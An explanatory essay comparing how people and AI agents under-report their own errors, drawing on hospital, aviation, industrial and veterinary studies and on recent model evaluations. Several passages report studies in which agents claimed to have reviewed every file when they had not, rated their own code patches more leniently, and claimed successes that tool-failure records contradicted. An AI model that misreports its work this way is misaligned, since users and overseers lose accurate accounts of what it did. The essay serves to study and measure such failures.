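# Whether people and AI systems under-report their own errors when asked to flag them

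## How an error goes unreported, and how that is measured

People who have to report their own mistakes report fewer than they make. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar shortfall when asked to check their own output. Flagging an error means telling someone, when asked, that part of one's own work is or may be wrong. Under-reporting means flagging fewer errors than one made, for whatever reason. Many hospitals rely on such reports as a main measure of safety, and software developers now often let a model review the code it wrote.

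Between 2016 and 2020, researchers in two Australian children's hospitals observed 5,137 doses of medicine being given to 1,530 patients and counted 2,883 clinical errors, 144 of them associated with actual harm to a child. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), then searched the hospitals' incident reporting system and found no reports of any of these errors.

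The machine case concerns agents, language models that can open files and run commands as well as write. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files and state how they had scoped the review. Each model could take in all the material at once, but the agent left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. It disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed to have covered everything in the other 409.

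Neither set of counts shows why errors went unreported. A nurse may not notice a wrong dose, may think it too trivial to report, or may keep quiet for fear of blame. An AI agent may have lost track of which files it had opened.

### From error to report

Zhao and Olivera (2006), in *Error reporting in organizations*, divide the path from a person's error to a report into three phases: error detection, situation assessment and the choice of a behavioural response. In plainer words, the person notices the error, judges whether it is the kind of thing one reports, and decides whether to tell. An error reaches the record only if it gets through all three, so the reporting rate is a product:

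P(reported) = P(noticed) × P(judged reportable, if noticed) × P(told, if judged reportable)

Suppose two teams each make 100 errors and report 15 of them. The quiet team notices 60, judges 30 of those reportable and reports 15, which gives a reporting rate of 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15. The inattentive team notices only 20.

| | Quiet team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
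| Noticed | 60 | 20 |
| Judged reportable | 30 | 18 |
| Reported | 15 | 15 |

A manager who sees only the reports cannot tell these teams apart, yet they need different remedies. Withholding means not reporting an error that one has noticed and thinks reportable. The quiet team withholds 15 reports and the inattentive team withholds 3. A promise of immunity that persuaded everybody to speak would therefore raise the quiet team's reports from 15 to 30, but the inattentive team's only from 15 to 18. If both teams instead noticed every error and the later steps stayed the same, the quiet team would file 25 reports and the inattentive team 75.

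Real data rarely separate all three steps. Li and colleagues also audited the charts of 7,785 patients and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had detected 580 of them, about 26%, and 25 had an incident report, or about one for every 23 detected. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of two Sydney teaching hospitals, found a similar pattern. Of 539 clinically important prescribing errors, staff detected 118 and reported 7.

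Li and colleagues conclude that failure to detect errors probably contributes a good deal to low reporting, and it must, since staff missed three quarters of the serious errors. But staff failed to report an even larger share of the errors they did detect. If they had detected all 2,224 errors and reported them at the same rate, only about 96 would have been reported. Another weakness of these figures as evidence on self-reporting is that the staff who detected an error may have been colleagues of the person who made it.

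They also combine judging that an error is reportable with deciding to report it. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), offers some evidence on judgement alone. It took harm events that an earlier investigation had identified and looked for them in the hospitals' own systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing, and staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. Harm events are not the same as errors, since a patient can be harmed without anyone making a mistake. Still, a large share of these events went unrecorded because of how staff defined harm, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

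### Finding out how many errors there were

The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the reporting rate, so the report count alone is not enough to determine either. Fifteen reports might come from 15 errors or from 1,500. In the Sydney study, the hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit, so ranking the two hospitals by reports would have reversed their order by error rate. Measuring under-reporting therefore requires a count of errors that does not depend on the people or models who made them.

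Researchers can get that count by planting the errors themselves, so that they know exactly how many there are and where. Auditing has a long record of such tests, and Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, note that reviewers of audit working papers rarely find more than half of the seeded errors. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files that their agents had to review. They first checked that a model shown only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. The drawback of planting errors is that it tests how well reviewers find someone else's errors, and they may not be equally good at finding their own.

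Record review covers errors that people really made, but only if they left a trace. It can also miss that an error was detected. Macquarie University's summary of the Sydney study noted that staff may have caught some of the "undetected" errors without recording this in the patient's notes. AI agents leave a much fuller record. Smyth and colleagues captured every command and result, and counted a file as covered if the agent had received at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the set. A separate model then compared the agent's final account with that measurement. The standard is lenient, since an agent could pass by reading one such line from each file.

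Direct observation reveals errors that charts omit, since a chart may show the right dose when the nurse gave the wrong one. In Sydney, observers followed 180 nurses through 7,451 drug administrations and found at least one clinical error in 2,043 of them, none of which had an incident report. Observation is expensive, and people may take more care while someone is watching. A confidential diary costs less, and van der Schaaf and Kanse used one to check a chemical plant's reporting system in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*. However, people can record only the errors they notice.

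Errors in computer code can be found with test suites, sets of automatic checks that a program either passes or fails. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (small changes to existing code) for real software problems, asked for a rating of each patch's correctness out of ten, and ran the official tests to see which patches worked. This method detects errors the models made naturally, with little effort, for many patches at once. However, a faulty patch can pass if no test covers the fault.

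### False flags, thresholds and AUROC

A study must also count false flags, which are reports of an error where there was none, because a worker who flagged every item would have a perfect reporting rate but the flags would be useless. When most of the work is sound, even a low rate of wrong flags produces many of them. Suppose the quiet team's 100 errors lie among 1,000 items, and the team wrongly flags 5% of the 900 good ones. It then raises 45 false flags and 15 true ones, so three-quarters of its flags are mistaken.

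When a model gives ratings, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or below which an item counts as flagged. Raising it catches more errors but also flags more correct items. To assess the ratings independently of the threshold, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item is rated lower than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

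Take eight patches, four wrong and four right, with a threshold of 5:

| | Wrong patches | Right patches | Flags | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 8 | 4 (one false) | 0.94 |
| Two points added to every rating | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10, 10 | 2 (none false) | 0.94 |
| Two points added to wrong patches only | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5, 7, 8, 8 | 3 (one false) | 0.72 |

In the original ratings, the wrong patch scores lower in 15 of the 16 possible pairings of a wrong patch with a right one, so AUROC is 15/16. Adding two points to every rating leaves AUROC unchanged but removes half the flags. A rater who is equally generous to all patches can therefore under-report badly and still rank them as well as before. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 restores the same four flags. If the rater is generous only to the wrong patches, changing the threshold cannot undo the effect,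 because the ratings hold less information about which patches are bad.

### Chat roles and whose work it is

A language model receives a conversation as one long text divided into turns. Each turn is labeled with a chat role, which marks the words as coming from the user, a tool such as a file reader, or the model itself (called the assistant). An experimenter can make these labels false by putting someone else's code in an assistant turn, a technique known as prefilling, or by giving the model its own code in a user turn as though somebody else had written it.

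Judging is on-policy when a model judges work it has just produced, and off-policy when the work comes from another source, such as a person, a different model or a fixed set of examples. Khullar and colleagues varied both the actual source of the work and how the conversation presented it. In one layout, the model wrote a patch and rated it in the same reply. In another, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, they put the patch in a user turn of a new conversation. Self-attribution bias is their term for a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

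Off-policy tests are easier to run because the same examples can be used for every model, but they can overstate how well a model detects its own errors. When Khullar and colleagues had the rating follow the patch in the same turn, AUROC was 0.99 on patches from another source and 0.89 on the model's own. A developer who set the rater's threshold using patches from another source would expect it to catch more errors than it does in use.

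### Three tasks that studies merge

Experiments on "self-checking" in models cover at least three different tasks, and a poor result in one says little about the others.

Having a model continue a text that contains a mistake tests whether it corrects the error unprompted or builds on it. A model that builds on the mistake has not withheld a report, because nobody asked for one. People can correct an error without reporting it, as the operators in van der Schaaf and Kanse's diary study mostly did.

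Khullar and colleagues tested how models rate their own work on request. The model still has to find the fault, as in unprompted correction, but it is explicitly asked to look. Whoever sets the threshold largely decides what is bad enough to report.

A model that is shown a record of a failure has little searching to do before it can report it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models a user's request and the record of a tool failure, such as an attachment that would not open or a test run that had crashed. Under an ordinary instruction to be accurate and helpful, 22.8% of the answers claimed a success that the record ruled out. Most of these false claims came from particular kinds of prompt. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, also high when the user wanted the failure concealed,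 and close to zero under neutral prompts. The tasks also differed between kinds of prompt, so the wording may not account for all of that gap.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the instructions while keeping the requests and failures the same. Telling the models to disclose what they could not do cut false claims of success to 9.3%. Requiring an answer in four fields (status, evidence, limitation, next action) cut them to 0.8%. The models could evidently use the information about the failure, so a lack of that information explains few of the false claims.

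The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues set fall between rating tasks and reports of a known failure. The agent's context already contained a record of the files it had opened, but no error message showed that it had missed any, so it had to compare that record with the list of files to find out. An agent that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file might have skipped the comparison, or made it and misreported the result.

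## The case that people withhold mistakes they know about

The simplest explanation for a missing report is that someone knew about the mistake but kept quiet for fear of punishment, shame or loss of standing. If this explains most under-reporting, the way to get more reports is to make it safer to admit mistakes.

People can withhold only the mistakes they notice, and there is some evidence that they do notice them. Gold and colleagues review psychological research in which people monitored their own speech and actions automatically, even when experimenters told them to ignore errors. They also argue that auditors know their own work better than a reviewer does, so they can find errors that the review missed. But a wrong diagnosis can be harder to notice than a slip of the tongue, because it may seem sound to the doctor who made it.

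People must also have something to lose by speaking. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on civil aviation from about 2005, Hudson points out that those who report their own actions may look foolish at best, and at worst may give somebody grounds to reprimand, dismiss or prosecute them. He thinks admitting a mistake is hard even when it did no harm, especially for senior professionals such as pilots and surgeons.

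Hospital staff describe similar fears. Ghobadian, Zahiri and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to reporting clinical errors in operating theatres and intensive care units*, interviewed 30 nurses and 15 physicians at a university hospital in Ahvaz, Iran. Nurses said that colleagues ostracised anyone who made an error, that supervisors criticised them severely and might refuse them leave, and that the error could go on their employment record. One said that nobody reports errors, for fear of "being seen as a culprit". Yet many of the nurses thought poor training was the biggest obstacle, and one was unsure exactly which errors to report. Interviews like these cannot measure how many reports fear prevents.

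Staff can also fear reporting errors where communication is fairly open. Tenza, Attafuah and colleagues (2022), in *Hospital managers' views on the state of patient safety culture*, held focus groups with 114 hospital managers in Ghana. Managers in all three regions praised the open communication in their units, but the discussions also revealed a fear of reporting and a lasting culture of blame. There was no standard policy on how to respond to an error, so managers responded in different ways, which makes it hard for staff to predict what will happen if they admit one.

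### When it pays to own up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to an economic model in which the authorities catch only some of the people who cause harm. They had areas such as environmental and safety regulation in mind, but someone who has made a mistake at work faces a choice of the same form. A person who weighs only the costs will disclose the mistake when

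cost of disclosing < chance of discovery × cost of being found out

Suppose a nurse has given a wrong dose, the chance of discovery is 10%, and the penalty is 100 units. The expected penalty for keeping quiet is then 0.10 × 100 = 10. If the hospital imposes the same penalty on nurses who own up, the nurse does much better by staying silent. Halving the penalty for disclosure would not be enough, because 50 is still far more than 10. For the nurse to do better by speaking up, the hospital would have to cut the penalty for disclosure below 10, or halve it and raise the chance of discovery above 50%.

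Errors can bring embarrassment as well as formal penalties. Suppose the nurse suffers embarrassment worth 15 whenever other people learn of the error, whether she tells them or they find out themselves.

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty either way | 115 | 0.10 × 115 = 11.5 | Silence |
| Half penalty for those who disclose | 65 | 11.5 | Silence |
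| No penalty for those who disclose | 15 | 11.5 | Silence |
| No penalty, and confidentiality cuts the embarrassment of disclosing to 5 | 5 | 11.5 | Disclosure |
| No penalty, and twice the chance of discovery | 15 | 0.20 × 115 = 23 | Disclosure |

Immunity alone fails in this example because guaranteed embarrassment outweighs a small risk of something worse. A real nurse might be somewhat more willing to speak up than the table indicates. Kaplow and Shavell note that people who report themselves trade an uncertain sanction for a certain one, and someone who dislikes risk will accept a sanction larger than the expected one to avoid the uncertainty.

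The rule also implies that, among errors equally damaging to admit, people will hide those least likely to be discovered. A manager would then hear mostly about mistakes that somebody else would probably have found anyway.

People may not actually decide this way. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, studied a French chemical plant that failed to report two production incidents to its regulator. He notes that research on why firms obey rules has found a mixture of motives, including social norms, peer pressure and internal power struggles. Disclosure can even be attractive. American companies that reported their own violations, mostly minor ones, to the Environmental Protection Agency seem to have done so to win its trust and reduce its scrutiny. The rule could include such benefits by subtracting them from the cost of disclosing, but unless somebody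 measures them independently, it could then fit almost any behaviour. The rule is more useful for predicting what happens when an employer or a government changes one of the costs.

### Surveys of clinicians and vets

In 2011, Jegathesan, Vitberg and Pusic sent an anonymous online questionnaire to paediatric doctors at a New York children's hospital (*A survey of mindset theories of intelligence and medical error self-reporting*, 2016). They asked how many errors affecting a patient each doctor had made in the previous six months, and how many the doctor had seen others make. Among the 170 doctors analysed, the median was 0 for their own errors and 2 for other people's. About 58% listed no error of their own.

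The doctors may have answered honestly, although Jegathesan and colleagues suggest that fear of social stigma may have lowered the numbers despite the anonymity. Each doctor can make only his or her own errors but can observe many colleagues. Suppose four of the ten doctors on a ward make one error each, and five colleagues witness each error. That produces 20 sightings, or two per doctor on average. If everyone answers honestly, the median doctor reports no errors of his or her own and the average doctor reports two by others, much as in New York.

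Doctors also had to decide for themselves what counted as an error. The questionnaire defined an error as something preventable that knowledgeable peers would judge to be wrong. Hudson describes a general tendency to blame other people's failures on their personal shortcomings, while a driver who has damaged a car will blame the traffic or poor visibility. A doctor might therefore sincerely count a colleague's wrong dose as an error but blame a similar one of her own on a chaotic shift.

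Jegathesan and colleagues had a more specific hypothesis about shame: doctors who believe intelligence is fixed would admit fewer errors, because a mistake may seem to them like a sign that they lack ability. These doctors listed no fewer errors than doctors who thought intelligence could grow. This is weak evidence against shame as an explanation, since most doctors listed zero or one error, leaving little variation to explain. The researchers call the result "far from conclusive". The survey also measured only what doctors would admit to a researcher, not what they report at work or intend to report.

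Alser, Böttcher and colleagues (2020), in *Undergraduate medical students' attitudes towards medical errors and patient safety*, came closer to measuring actual reporting. They asked 338 medical students in the Gaza Strip what they had done about errors during their clinical training. Thirty-eight students said they had made at least one error, and 24 of them (63%) had told a supervisor. Of the 130 students who had seen a colleague make an error, only 37 (28%) had told a supervisor.

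The Gaza students were readier to report their own errors than their colleagues', the opposite of what one would expect if people kept quiet only to protect themselves from punishment. However, reporting a colleague has its own risks, such as a reputation as a snitch, and a witness may assume that the person responsible will speak up. So the comparison doesn't rule out fear of punishment, but it counts against the idea that people are especially secretive about their own mistakes.

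The closest these surveys come to counting people who withheld a known mistake is the 14 students who told no supervisor about their own error. Alser and colleagues did not establish why these students kept quiet or whether they thought the error was worth reporting. Only 59% of all the students rejected the idea that harmless errors don't need to be reported, so some of the 14 may have thought their error didn't need reporting.

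On the other hand, a student who hid an error from a supervisor may have hidden it from the questionnaire too. If just 20 of the 300 students who reported no error had made one and told nobody, the share of students with an error who told a supervisor would fall from 24 in 38 (63%) to 24 in 58 (41%). The students who admitted an error also had slightly better attitudes to patient safety than the rest, averaging 5.0 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale, so they may not be typical.

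Alser and colleagues also asked the students about their attitudes, which were consistent with how they said they behaved. About 52% said they would feel comfortable reporting their own errors however serious the outcome, compared with 40% for other people's errors.

The most recent of these surveys asked people why they had kept quiet. Montag, Kleinsorgen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding error culture in veterinary medicine*, analysed answers from 1,102 vets in German-speaking countries. Of these, 745 (68%) said they had disclosed at least one error of their own that had affected an animal's health or welfare. Another 246 said they had never reported an error, and gave these reasons:

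| Reason for never reporting an error | Vets naming it, out of 246 |
|---|---|
| The error seemed irrelevant | 130 (53%) |
| No errors had occurred | 46 (19%) |
| Fear of the animal owner's emotional reaction | 46 (19%) |
| Worry about professional consequences | 28 (11%) |
| Worry about legal consequences | 26 (11%) |
| Worry about personal reputation | 26 (11%) |
| Worry about a supervisor's emotional reaction | 24 (10%) |

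The numbers add up to more than 246, so some vets must have chosen several reasons. The share who named at least one fear could be anywhere from 19%, if the same people chose all the fears, to 61%, if every fear came from a different person. Fear therefore mattered to at least a sizeable minority of the vets, whereas the chemical plant operators in van der Schaaf and Kanse's diary study did not give it as a reason. The most common answer among the vets was that the error did not matter.

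That answer may make the vets look better than their real motives would. Etienne warns that people asked why they did something in the past can give justifications instead of the motives they had at the time, and "it was irrelevant" is easier to write than "I was afraid". Some vets did describe concealment in their free comments. One wrote that "it seems better to conceal them or to gloss over them" than to admit mistakes directly, because the consequences can be far-reaching. Another complained that reactions to the same incident depended on which team member was responsible.

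However, about 87% of the vets said they usually discussed their own errors with colleagues, while 54% worked in places with no formal reporting system and only 4% had an anonymous one. Telling a trusted colleague carries little risk, so fear could explain why vets discuss errors with colleagues but don't formally report them. The lack of a reporting system would explain it equally well.

Visible errors may also be the ones that reach managers. Vets who had disclosed an error ranked diagnosis as the activity most associated with errors, followed by drug doses and surgery. Supervisors ranking the reports they had received put dealings with animal owners first, followed by billing and then diagnosis. The disclosure rule predicts this difference, since an owner who receives a wrong bill is likely to complain whatever the vet does. But a complaint also alerts the vet to the error, so the same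 pattern could arise without anyone hiding anything.

Like the Gaza survey, this one measured people's recollections of their own behaviour. It also counted people, though counting errors would be more useful. The 68% would include a vet who had disclosed one error out of fifty as well as one who had disclosed every error.

### Changing what people have to fear

If fear keeps people from reporting their errors, they should report more when they have less to fear. *Reporting Self-Made Errors* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2013) tested this in a professional services setting by comparing two workplace climates. In an open climate, people accept errors as normal as long as whoever made them learns from them and does not repeat them. In a blame climate, anyone who admits an error or is caught making one can expect to be blamed. The study looked at what people believed a colleague would do after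 discovering an error that the colleague had made and nobody else was likely to find.

People expected their colleagues to be more willing to report such errors in the open climate. This agrees with the disclosure rule, because when an error is very unlikely to be discovered, staying silent carries almost no risk and even mild blame should be enough to keep someone quiet. But the study measured people's beliefs about their colleagues' willingness, not that willingness itself or whether anyone reported an error.

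In a 2010 experiment, Gold and the same two colleagues gave more than 190 auditors a case involving an error and asked how willing they would be to report it. The error had come to light after the detailed review of the working papers but before the client published its accounts, and it strongly suggested a serious misstatement in those accounts. The researchers varied the office climate, whether the auditor or a peer had made the error, and whether it was mechanical, such as a wrong calculation, or conceptual, such as a misapplied procedure.

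Gold and colleagues found that auditors were more willing overall to report errors in an open climate than in a blame climate, and more willing to report their own errors than a peer's. But the climate affected only their willingness to report a peer's errors. In a blame climate, auditors were more willing to report their own errors than a peer's, and in an open climate this difference disappeared. On this evidence, blame makes auditors protect each other, though they say they would report their own errors in either climate.

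The two studies disagree about whether blame stops people from reporting their own errors. People expect it to stop their colleagues, but auditors say it would not stop them personally. People may exaggerate how fearful others are. They may also overstate their own honesty, and if so, asking about their colleagues is a better way to learn what they would do themselves.

In *Walking the Talk?*, Gold, Detzen and colleagues offer some support for the view that people withhold mistakes they know about. They found that auditors expressed an open attitude to learning from errors but in practice used defensive strategies because they feared repercussions. What auditors say about errors is therefore a poor guide to what they will do with a real one. The experiments also conflict on which errors the climate affects most. In the 2010 study it affected only mechanical errors, whereas in the 2013 study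 it had more effect on conceptual ones.

Aviation provides evidence of what people actually do. In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which protects people who report incidents. Hudson wrote that it offered limited immunity if the report arrived within 10 days and the event involved neither a crime nor an accident. He added that the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces aviation rules, typically offered little immunity itself.

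Excluding accidents makes sense under the disclosure rule. The authorities will learn of an accident anyway, so they gain little by offering immunity for reporting it. They are much less likely to hear about a near miss that only the crew noticed. However, Hudson does not compare reporting before and after the immunity was introduced, so the American system illustrates the theory without testing it.

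A 2001 Danish law comes closer to a test. It gave air traffic staff immunity from prosecution and discipline for any event they reported within 72 hours, except accidents and cases of sabotage or substance abuse. It also required them to report, kept their identities confidential and set penalties for anyone who broke that confidentiality.

Hudson quotes figures from the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. Before the law, staff reported about 15 losses of separation (aircraft coming too close together) a year. Two years after it took effect, they reported 40 to 50 a year.

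If the true number of losses of separation stayed the same, staff had reported at most 30% to 38% of them before the new law, and a smaller share if some still went unreported under it. However, air traffic may have grown in the meantime, and Hudson does not give the true number. Staff were already reporting losses of separation before 2001, so they probably knew that these events were reportable.

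The system also received 980 reports of all kinds in its first year, 20 of them in the first 24 hours. The total is harder to interpret because staff had previously reported only losses of separation, so many of the new reports may concern events that nobody had thought of as reportable.

The Danish figures measure behaviour, and they are the best evidence here that people withhold errors they know about. But they cannot show how much of the increase came from immunity, because the law also made disclosures confidential and made silence a breach of duty.

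Removing a penalty may also achieve little if people do not believe it is gone. Hudson describes a decision chart that safety specialists designed to show which actions were unacceptable and which were honest mistakes. Workers usually saw it as "ten ways to get sacked", and it did not bring the benefits its designers expected. The Danish law's penalties for breaking confidentiality may have helped it avoid this problem by giving staff a reason to trust the promise.

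### Errors the respondents never noticed

Every survey here covers only errors that the respondent knew about. Of 38 Gaza students, 24 said they told a supervisor about their error, but the 38 do not include anyone who gave a wrong dose and never found out. The 46 vets who said they had made no errors may not have noticed any.

If people miss most of their own errors, withholding may account for only a small part of under-reporting. Suppose each of the 38 students noticed one error and missed three, roughly the ratio among serious prescribing errors in the Sydney chart audit. The group would then have made 152 errors and reported 24. Of the 128 unreported errors, the students would have knowingly withheld 14, or about one in nine.

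## The case that people miss their mistakes or see no reason to report them

People may stay silent about an error without meaning to hide it, because they don't know they made it or think it too unimportant to report. If these are the main reasons for silence, offering immunity will produce few extra reports.

### Errors that operators put right themselves

Van der Schaaf and Kanse describe a chemical plant in the Netherlands whose 200 employees reported few of their own errors, even though the plant guaranteed that nobody would be punished for reporting an incident. This suggests that fear was not the main obstacle there. The plant's near-miss reporting system had run for about seven years and drew about two reports a day, on minor damage, dangerous situations and near misses (failures that somebody corrected in time to prevent an accident).

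Yet when researchers reanalysed 50 of these reports, they found very few in which people described their own errors. Even errors that people had corrected before any harm was done were missing, though these should be among the least embarrassing to admit. When the researchers asked managers, safety staff and operators for possible explanations, most thought operators might be afraid or ashamed.

Van der Schaaf and Kanse then asked all the operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep a confidential diary for 15 working days, separate from the plant's own system. Of the 24 operators, 21 took part. Whenever they realised they had recovered from one of their own errors, they filled in a short form. They described what had gone wrong, what could have happened, who had discovered the error, how they had put it right and what consequences remained. They also stated whether they would have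 reported the event to the near-miss system (yes, no or maybe), and why.

The operators answered the last question in their own words. This improved on Clarke's 1998 survey of train drivers, which van der Schaaf and Kanse considered probably the most comprehensive earlier study. Clarke gave drivers six reasons to choose from, and the 12 incidents she asked about involved dangerous situations, faulty equipment and other people's errors, but not the driver's own errors.

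The operators recorded 33 recoveries and said they would have reported 3 of them. They gave no reason in 5 of the other 30 cases. In the remaining 25, two coders identified 32 reasons and separately sorted them into six categories the researchers had already prepared. The coders agreed on 28 of the 32 and settled the rest by discussion.

| Reason for not reporting | Example from the diaries |
|---|---|
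| The event held no lesson | People already knew about the confusing situation |
| The event did not suit the system | The system is not meant for this kind of event |
| The operator made a full recovery | The operator had made the mistake and corrected it |
| No consequences remained | The mistake had no consequences |
| Other | The operator was too busy at the time |
| Fear or shame | None |

The result surprised some of the plant's managers and safety staff, who had expected fear or shame to be a major reason for not reporting errors. The operators also rated the potential consequences of these errors as highly, on average, as those of the incidents that people normally reported. Some of the managers and safety staff had expected them to say that the errors could never have led to much.

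The difference was in how the events ended. At most 5 of the 33 diary errors had lasting consequences, all minor. Of the 50 reported incidents, 20 led to minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard persisted for a significant time before it was corrected. The operators seem to have judged their errors by what happened, whereas a safety manager also wants to know what could have happened. An operator who nearly releases a toxic gas but closes the valve in time has no damage to report, even though the next operator may not close it in time.

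The operators knew about every error they recorded in their diaries, so failure to notice cannot explain why they left these errors unreported. Most of the reasons belong to the second step from error to report, judging whether an error is reportable. Lack of time belongs to the third step, because an operator who thinks an error is reportable but is too busy to report it is withholding it, even if fear is not a reason.

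The diary also gives a rough idea of how much the plant's system missed. One shift recorded 33 recoveries in 15 working days, or 2.2 a day, while the whole plant filed two reports a day on every kind of incident. If three shifts worked each day and the others were similar, operators were recovering from six or seven of their own errors daily.

The same arithmetic suggests that even 3 in 33 is too high. If each shift reported 3 of its own errors every 15 working days, three shifts would produce 9 of the about 30 reports the plant received in that time. But the reanalysis found very few reports of the reporter's own errors. The other shifts may have made fewer errors, or the 50 reports may have been unusual. Operators may also have said they would report errors that they would not have reported in practice.

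### Whether the diary rules out fear

Fear did not appear in the operators' answers, although many people at the plant had expected it to. As with the auditing experiments of Gold and colleagues, either people overestimate other people's fear or they understate their own, and we cannot tell from the diary which is true.

Operators had some reason to be candid, since the diary was confidential and went to a researcher from outside the plant. Van der Schaaf and Kanse found them open and frank, but add that the operators would not otherwise have shared this information with management and safety staff. The operators may have thought the errors too trivial to mention. They may also have trusted the researcher more than their managers, which would be a mild form of the fear that none of them wrote down.

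The sample is also small. Even if fear were the reason in 11% of such cases, and operators always admitted it, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 25 stated reasons would be fear. Operators gave no reason in the other 5 cases. If fear explained all of those, it would account for 17% of the 30 errors that operators did not say they would report. Fear could therefore have played a minor role, but it could be the main cause only if many operators disguised their reasons.

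An operator who says "I put it right myself" may honestly judge that there was nothing to report, or may be politely saying that nobody would ever know. The disclosure rule from the economic model of self-reporting gives a reason to suspect the second in some cases. A fully corrected error leaves almost no trace, so even a little embarrassment could outweigh the risk of discovery.

Comparing how operators report their own and other people's errors would help to separate these readings. Operators who think corrected errors are not worth reporting should also leave out a colleague's corrected errors, while operators who are protecting their own reputations have no such reason to do so. The many near misses reported to the plant's system are not clear evidence for the second reading, because they more often had lasting consequences and operators may have reported them for that reason. Van der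 Schaaf and Kanse did not compare equally complete recoveries from operators' own errors and from other people's.

Operators also chose what to write down. They may have left out their most embarrassing errors, forgotten some during a busy shift, or decided that others were too small even for the diary. The study did not cover errors they failed to correct. The diary therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people in a workplace they trust may leave most of the errors they correct unreported, chiefly because they see no point in reporting them.

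### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Van der Schaaf and Kanse write that Lawton and Parker (2002) found health professionals more likely to report an event if it had harmed a patient, and that near misses were likely to go unreported. This agrees with what the chemical plant's operators wrote. However, reviews of patients' records show that hospital staff also fail to report a great deal of serious harm.

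*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of detecting harm at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The researchers randomly sampled 795 adult patients admitted in October 2004. Trained reviewers searched each patient's record for triggers, such as an abnormal test result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. When they found one, they looked for an adverse event, meaning an injury to which medical care had contributed, and a physician checked their findings.

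This method found 354 adverse events. An automated search of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4. None of those 4 was among the 22 events in the two most severe categories, which included 8 deaths.

The three counts add up to the study's total of 393 events, so it is unclear how the study would have counted an event found by two methods. A fuller review at one of the hospitals avoids this problem. Reviewers there looked at everything known about each patient, including earlier and later care, and found that voluntary reports had identified none of the patients who had suffered an adverse event. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger method, partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. But a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse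 events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, also concluded that voluntary reporting finds few adverse events, about 4% of those that trigger-based reviews find.

These figures again count harm rather than errors, because Classen and colleagues did not try to judge which injuries were preventable. The figures also do not show whether staff failed to notice the harm, thought it not worth reporting or kept quiet about it.

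The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) goes further by examining why events went unreported. In a national sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, physicians reviewing records had identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. Investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event and, if not, why not. The hospitals gave answers for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40.

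| Hospital administrators' explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not see the event as reportable | 62% |
| – No perceptible error had caused it | 12% |
| – It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – It did little harm, or staff had relieved the harm | 11% |
| – It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| – Symptoms became apparent after discharge | 5% |
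| – The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – No explanation | 2% |
| Staff commonly report such events but did not report this one | 25% |
| Staff reported the event | 14% |

(The percentages do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Some of these explanations resemble the operators' reasons. Staff overlooked harm because it was familiar or because they had already dealt with it. Other explanations involve failing to notice the harm or the error. A nurse cannot report an infection that appears after the patient has gone home, and someone who sees no error behind an injury may have missed one.

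By a rough estimate from the table, failing to recognise events as reportable and failing to report recognised events contributed about equally to under-reporting. Administrators judged that staff would have recognised about 38% of the events as reportable. Staff reported 14% of all events, a little over a third of the number they would have recognised. If they had reported every event they recognised, the reporting rate would have risen to 38%. If instead they had recognised every event but still reported only a little over a third, it would have risen to about 37%. Either change alone would have left nearly two thirds of the events unreported.

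This estimate depends on the administrators, who were explaining about two years later why other people had not reported events. They classified events by what staff would normally recognise, and could not know what a particular nurse had thought. They suspected that staff did not report the recognisable events because they lacked time or assumed a colleague would do it. Fear does not appear in their explanations or in the diaries, but administrators are among the people frightened staff would be least likely to tell.

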